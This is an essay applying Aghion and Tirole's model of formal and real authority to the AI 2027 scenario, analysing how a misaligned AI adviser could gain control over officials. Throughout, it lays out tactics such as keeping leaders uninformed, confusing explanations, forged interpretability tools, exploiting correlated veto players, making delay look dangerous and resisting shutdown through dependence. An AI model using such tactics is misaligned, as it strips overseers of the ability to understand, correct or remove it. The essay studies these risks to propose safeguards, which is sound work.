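Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how a subordinate can end up in control while the boss keeps every legal right, including the right to overrule the subordinate. The boss won't want to use that right if the subordinate knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart, because she would risk choosing something worse.

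In their model, a leader and an adviser consider several projects that look the same until somebody investigates. At least one would be very bad for the leader, so if nobody knows anything, she does nothing. She finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the adviser finds out with probability e. If she is informed, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the adviser is informed, she approves the one the adviser likes best. The adviser therefore effectively decides with probability

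(1 − E) × e

If the adviser is informed 90 percent of the time (e = 0.9) and the leader 80 percent (E = 0.8), the adviser decides 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, or 18 percent, of cases. If E falls to 0.2, the adviser decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72 percent. The adviser's share rises because the leader knows less about what she is signing, even though the adviser has become no more persuasive or knowledgeable and the leader has kept all her legal powers.

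The notes to AI 2027 give a rough idea of how low E could be at OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that if the company uses 1 percent of its computing power on a monitor that needs a tenth as much to run as Agent-4, it can check about a tenth of Agent-4's processing. Even if the company fully understood everything it checked, E would be only 0.1. With e = 0.9, Agent-4 would effectively decide 81 percent of the time.

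Aghion and Tirole list several things that shift real authority to a subordinate, including an overloaded boss and urgent decisions. The scenario has plenty of both. Kokotajlo and Lifland also imagine Agent-5's military work including analysis of the data that close to a million people in American intelligence now process. That would further reduce E, the president's chance of learning the facts independently, because a president could no longer use the intelligence agencies to check Agent-5's claims about China.

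Trust also reduces E, even when the leader is behaving sensibly. In the model, the leader decides how much effort to put into informing herself, and she makes less effort if the adviser is well informed and shares her aims. Let α be the share of her best possible gain that she can expect from the adviser's favourite project. If learning costs her E²/2 of that best gain, her best choice is

E = 1 − αe

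With a mediocre adviser whose aims differ a lot from hers, say e = 0.5 and α = 0.3, she chooses E = 0.85, and the adviser decides in about 8 percent of cases. With an excellent adviser who seems to want almost exactly what she wants, say e = 0.9 and α = 0.95, she chooses E = 0.145, and the adviser decides in about 77 percent. She is right to save her time if α really is 0.95, but in the takeover scenarios she is wrong about α and has stopped doing the work that might have revealed her mistake.

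The model also partly supports the critics. In the basic version, the leader approves proposals without checking them because the adviser's favourite project never makes her worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the serious options would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the adviser proves that its proposal isn't the harmful one.

Suppose a proposal would bring a gain of 1 if the adviser is loyal and a loss of 50 if it isn't. The leader should approve it only if she is more than 98 percent sure of the adviser's loyalty. At 96 percent she should refuse, although she could still reasonably take the same adviser's word on farm subsidies. A government could apply this by setting a higher standard of proof for decisions it couldn't undo, such as taking humans out of the loop. The standard wouldn't help if the adviser could forge the proof, as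 Agent-5 does with its fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts.

An adviser with different aims also has a reason to keep the leader uninformed. In the model, when the leader has formal authority, the adviser gains from helping her learn only if her favourite project is worth enough to it. With e = 0.9, that means more than 90 percent as much as its own favourite. Otherwise the adviser does better if she stays ignorant and approves what it suggests. Agent-4's needlessly confusing explanations to OpenBrain's staff fit this pattern.

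### Five approvals

One objection to the adviser route is that a government contains many *veto players*, people or bodies whose agreement is needed to change a policy. Suppose the economic zones need approval from the President, the House, the Senate, a state governor and a court. If the AI has an 80 percent chance of getting each approval, and the five decide independently, its chance of getting them all is 0.8 to the power of 5, or 33 percent. At 95 percent each, its chance is 77 percent, so it would still fail almost a quarter of the time, and the zones are only one of the four decisions.

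The scenario's defenders can reply that five bodies advised by the same AI are far from independent. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that Agent-5 finds an argument that works on nearly everyone, such as a frightening report on Chinese drones, and that each body then has a 98 percent chance of approving. If Agent-5 finds no such argument, each has a 26 percent chance. Each body's overall chance of approving is still 80 percent, but the chance that all five approve is 68 percent, about double what it would be if they decided independently.

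Legislators can act together without any AI. On 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, both houses of Congress authorised the use of military force by a combined 518 votes to one, all reacting to the same event. To unite them in the same way, Agent-5 would have to make China look about as threatening as those attacks, using evidence that few people could see.

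Dependence can also work against the AI by making it more likely that all five refuse. In this example the chance is about 6 percent, compared with about 0.03 percent if their decisions were independent. If one of them caught Agent-5 forging evidence and told the others, Agent-5 could lose everyone's trust in a day. An AI that advised only the President would have more people to win over, but would lose less if one person discovered its deception.

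Keeping one of the five bodies from relying on the AI would help somewhat, but its willingness to refuse matters more than its independence. If the court used only human clerks and still approved 80 percent of the time, the chance of all five approvals would fall from 68 to 55 percent. With a more sceptical court that approved half the time, the chance would fall to 35 percent.

Other features of real politics make the calculation less reassuring. The AI can try again, and three independent attempts, each with a 33 percent chance, would give it about a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once. However, people who have refused a plan twice will often refuse it a third time. The AI can also look for a route that needs fewer approvals, such as a contract amendment instead of a law.

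Some veto players, such as courts, act only when somebody asks them to. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him, 6 to 3. AI 2027 discusses a similar seizure, in which the government would use the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain its competitors' data centres. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the competitors' chief executives resist, and suggest that the government might buy them off. In the slowdown ending, the executives accept token payments and positions in the merged company. None of them sues, so no court can strike down the seizure.

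Veto players also make an AI hard to remove once it is in place, because they protect whatever arrangement already exists, and by mid-2028 that arrangement includes Agent-5. If removing it also took five independent approvals, each with an 80 percent chance of being granted, the attempt would fail about two times out of three. Aghion and Tirole argue similarly that a subordinate in a firm gains real authority if several superiors must all agree before they can intervene. A government could avoid this problem by requiring many approvals to give an AI more power and only one to take the power away. For example, any one of several officials could suspend the AI's access to weapons for 30 days.

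Officials would also need to be able to suspend the AI adviser without doing too much damage. Aghion and Tirole describe an arrangement in which a subordinate can act without approval and the boss can stop the work later, but stopping it does some harm. The boss steps in only if the harm she has found is greater than the harm of stopping. Aghion and Tirole compare this to impeachment, which lets a legislature take back a president's authority, but only through a difficult procedure. In December 2027, OpenBrain would lose its lead over China if it shut down Agent-5. By the end of 2028, a shutdown would also close factories that make a million robots a month and put their workers out of a job. Officials would therefore need much stronger evidence of disloyalty each month to justify a shutdown, and the adviser controls most of that evidence.

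### How an AI differs from a biased human adviser

A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argued, with low confidence, that AI advisers would be in much the same position as human technical advisers. In the commenter's view, human advisers are often quite misaligned too, in that they exaggerate the threats in their own field or let their politics influence their advice. Leaders sometimes trust them too much and sometimes too little. The commenter considered this a real problem, but one that hasn't been deadly to democracies.

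The commenter also expected developers to restrict what their AIs say on the biggest issues, such as whether AIs are misaligned. They probably would, but this may not help. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 answers questions about the AI race by saying that there are serious theoretical concerns but current methods seem to work well in practice, and OpenBrain's staff find this sober and sensible. A company that controls what its AI says about safety could easily end up with one that repeats the company's own optimism.

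Rushing replied that misaligned human advisers have done limited damage because none of them could easily influence many other decision-makers, and because leaders still did nearly all of the important thinking themselves. Leaders considered whether an adviser's claims were true and what the adviser stood to gain, and they talked to people who disagreed. A strong AI could advise everyone at once and filter what they read.

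Human experts share some biases because they go to the same universities and read the same journals. But an admiral and a treasury official seldom exaggerate in the same direction, so their errors partly cancel out. If both relied on the same AI, they would share its errors.

The two then found they had been imagining different AIs. The commenter usually thinks about systems between Agent-3 and Agent-4, while Rushing was thinking of ones between Agent-4 and Agent-5, which would be at least as good as the best people at making decisions. The commenter agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to such systems on every question of strategy. Both therefore ended up treating the AI's competence, rather than its persuasiveness, as the main source of danger.

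This agreement means the comparison with human advisers still holds for weaker systems. The commenter thinks it would fail if leaders could no longer understand their choices, even with help from advisers who argued against each other, and if the simple default options had become catastrophic. The second condition matters because a president who can't follow an argument about missile defence can usually postpone the decision, but he can't do so safely if China really is about to gain the ability to destroy his nuclear forces. Agent-5 therefore benefits from making delay look dangerous, whether or not it is.

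### Presidents and their experts

Three decisions by American presidents show how much depends on what a leader can find out independently. They are famous cases rather than a fair sample, so we can't infer from them how often leaders defer.

In April 1961 John F. Kennedy approved a CIA plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, where Cuban forces defeated them within three days. Kennedy had ruled out sending American troops. *The "Confessions" of Allen Dulles* (Vandenbroucke 1984) examines notes left by Dulles, who headed the CIA at the time. The notes show that the planners had expected Kennedy to send troops after all if the landing was about to fail, and had seen no need to press him on a point that might have made him cancel it. Secrecy had also kept the CIA's own intelligence analysts out of the planning, so the people who recommended the landing also judged its chances.

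In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, Kennedy had little information of his own (a low E) and overestimated how closely his advisers' preferences matched his (α). They were loyal Americans who agreed with him about Fidel Castro but disagreed with him on one question, which proved decisive. An AI adviser could similarly share a president's views on nearly everything and still mislead him about the few decisions that would give it more power.

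Eighteen months later, Kennedy overruled the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had urged him to bomb the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. *Essence of Decision* (Allison and Zelikow 1999) describes nearly a week of secret debate in which his advisers argued for different options. Americans learned only decades later that the Soviet forces in Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

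Kennedy had learned to distrust confident experts, but distrust alone would not have given him a better plan. He also had photographs that several people could interpret, advisers from different departments who disagreed, and six days before he had to announce a decision. If every department had consulted Agent-5, he could have heard much less disagreement in the same meetings. An adviser that wanted the air strike could also have told him the missiles would be ready the next morning.

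Gerald Ford's experience in 1976 is a warning against relying on agreement among experts. After a new strain of swine flu killed a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the head of the Centers for Disease Control, David Sencer, recommended vaccinating the entire population. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes how Ford called in leading scientists, asked whether anyone disagreed, and offered to speak privately with anyone who had doubts. Nobody took up the offer. The pandemic never came, and in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, officials stopped the programme because some of them had developed a rare paralysing illness.

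Ford did what a careful leader should do, but it barely raised E. The scientists largely shared the same assumptions, and Sencer's memo had presented the choice as one between acting immediately and risking a disaster. The government could have made the vaccine and stored it until the flu reappeared, but this option got little attention. Sencer was sincere and had nothing to hide, but an insincere adviser could have produced the same agreement among honest experts by choosing which options to present.

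The strongest resistance to the flu programme came from outside the government. Insurance companies refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, which delayed the programme until August, when Congress made the government liable for injuries. The insurers would not have been on any list of officials who had to approve the programme. Agent-5's zones would face similar unexpected resistance from insurers, landowners and suppliers, and would probably need more than five approvals. In the scenario, few of these people would want to refuse because there is so much money to be made.

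Both advisers also lost their jobs over these failures. Dulles left the CIA before the end of 1961, and the next administration removed Sencer in 1977. Democracies survive bad advice partly because the results become visible and somebody else takes over. The Bay of Pigs plan took three days to fail, and the flu programme took less than a year. Agent-5's advice would take much longer to look bad. The zones it recommends in 2028 produce robots, high wages and enormous profits, and officials would see little wrong with them until 2030.
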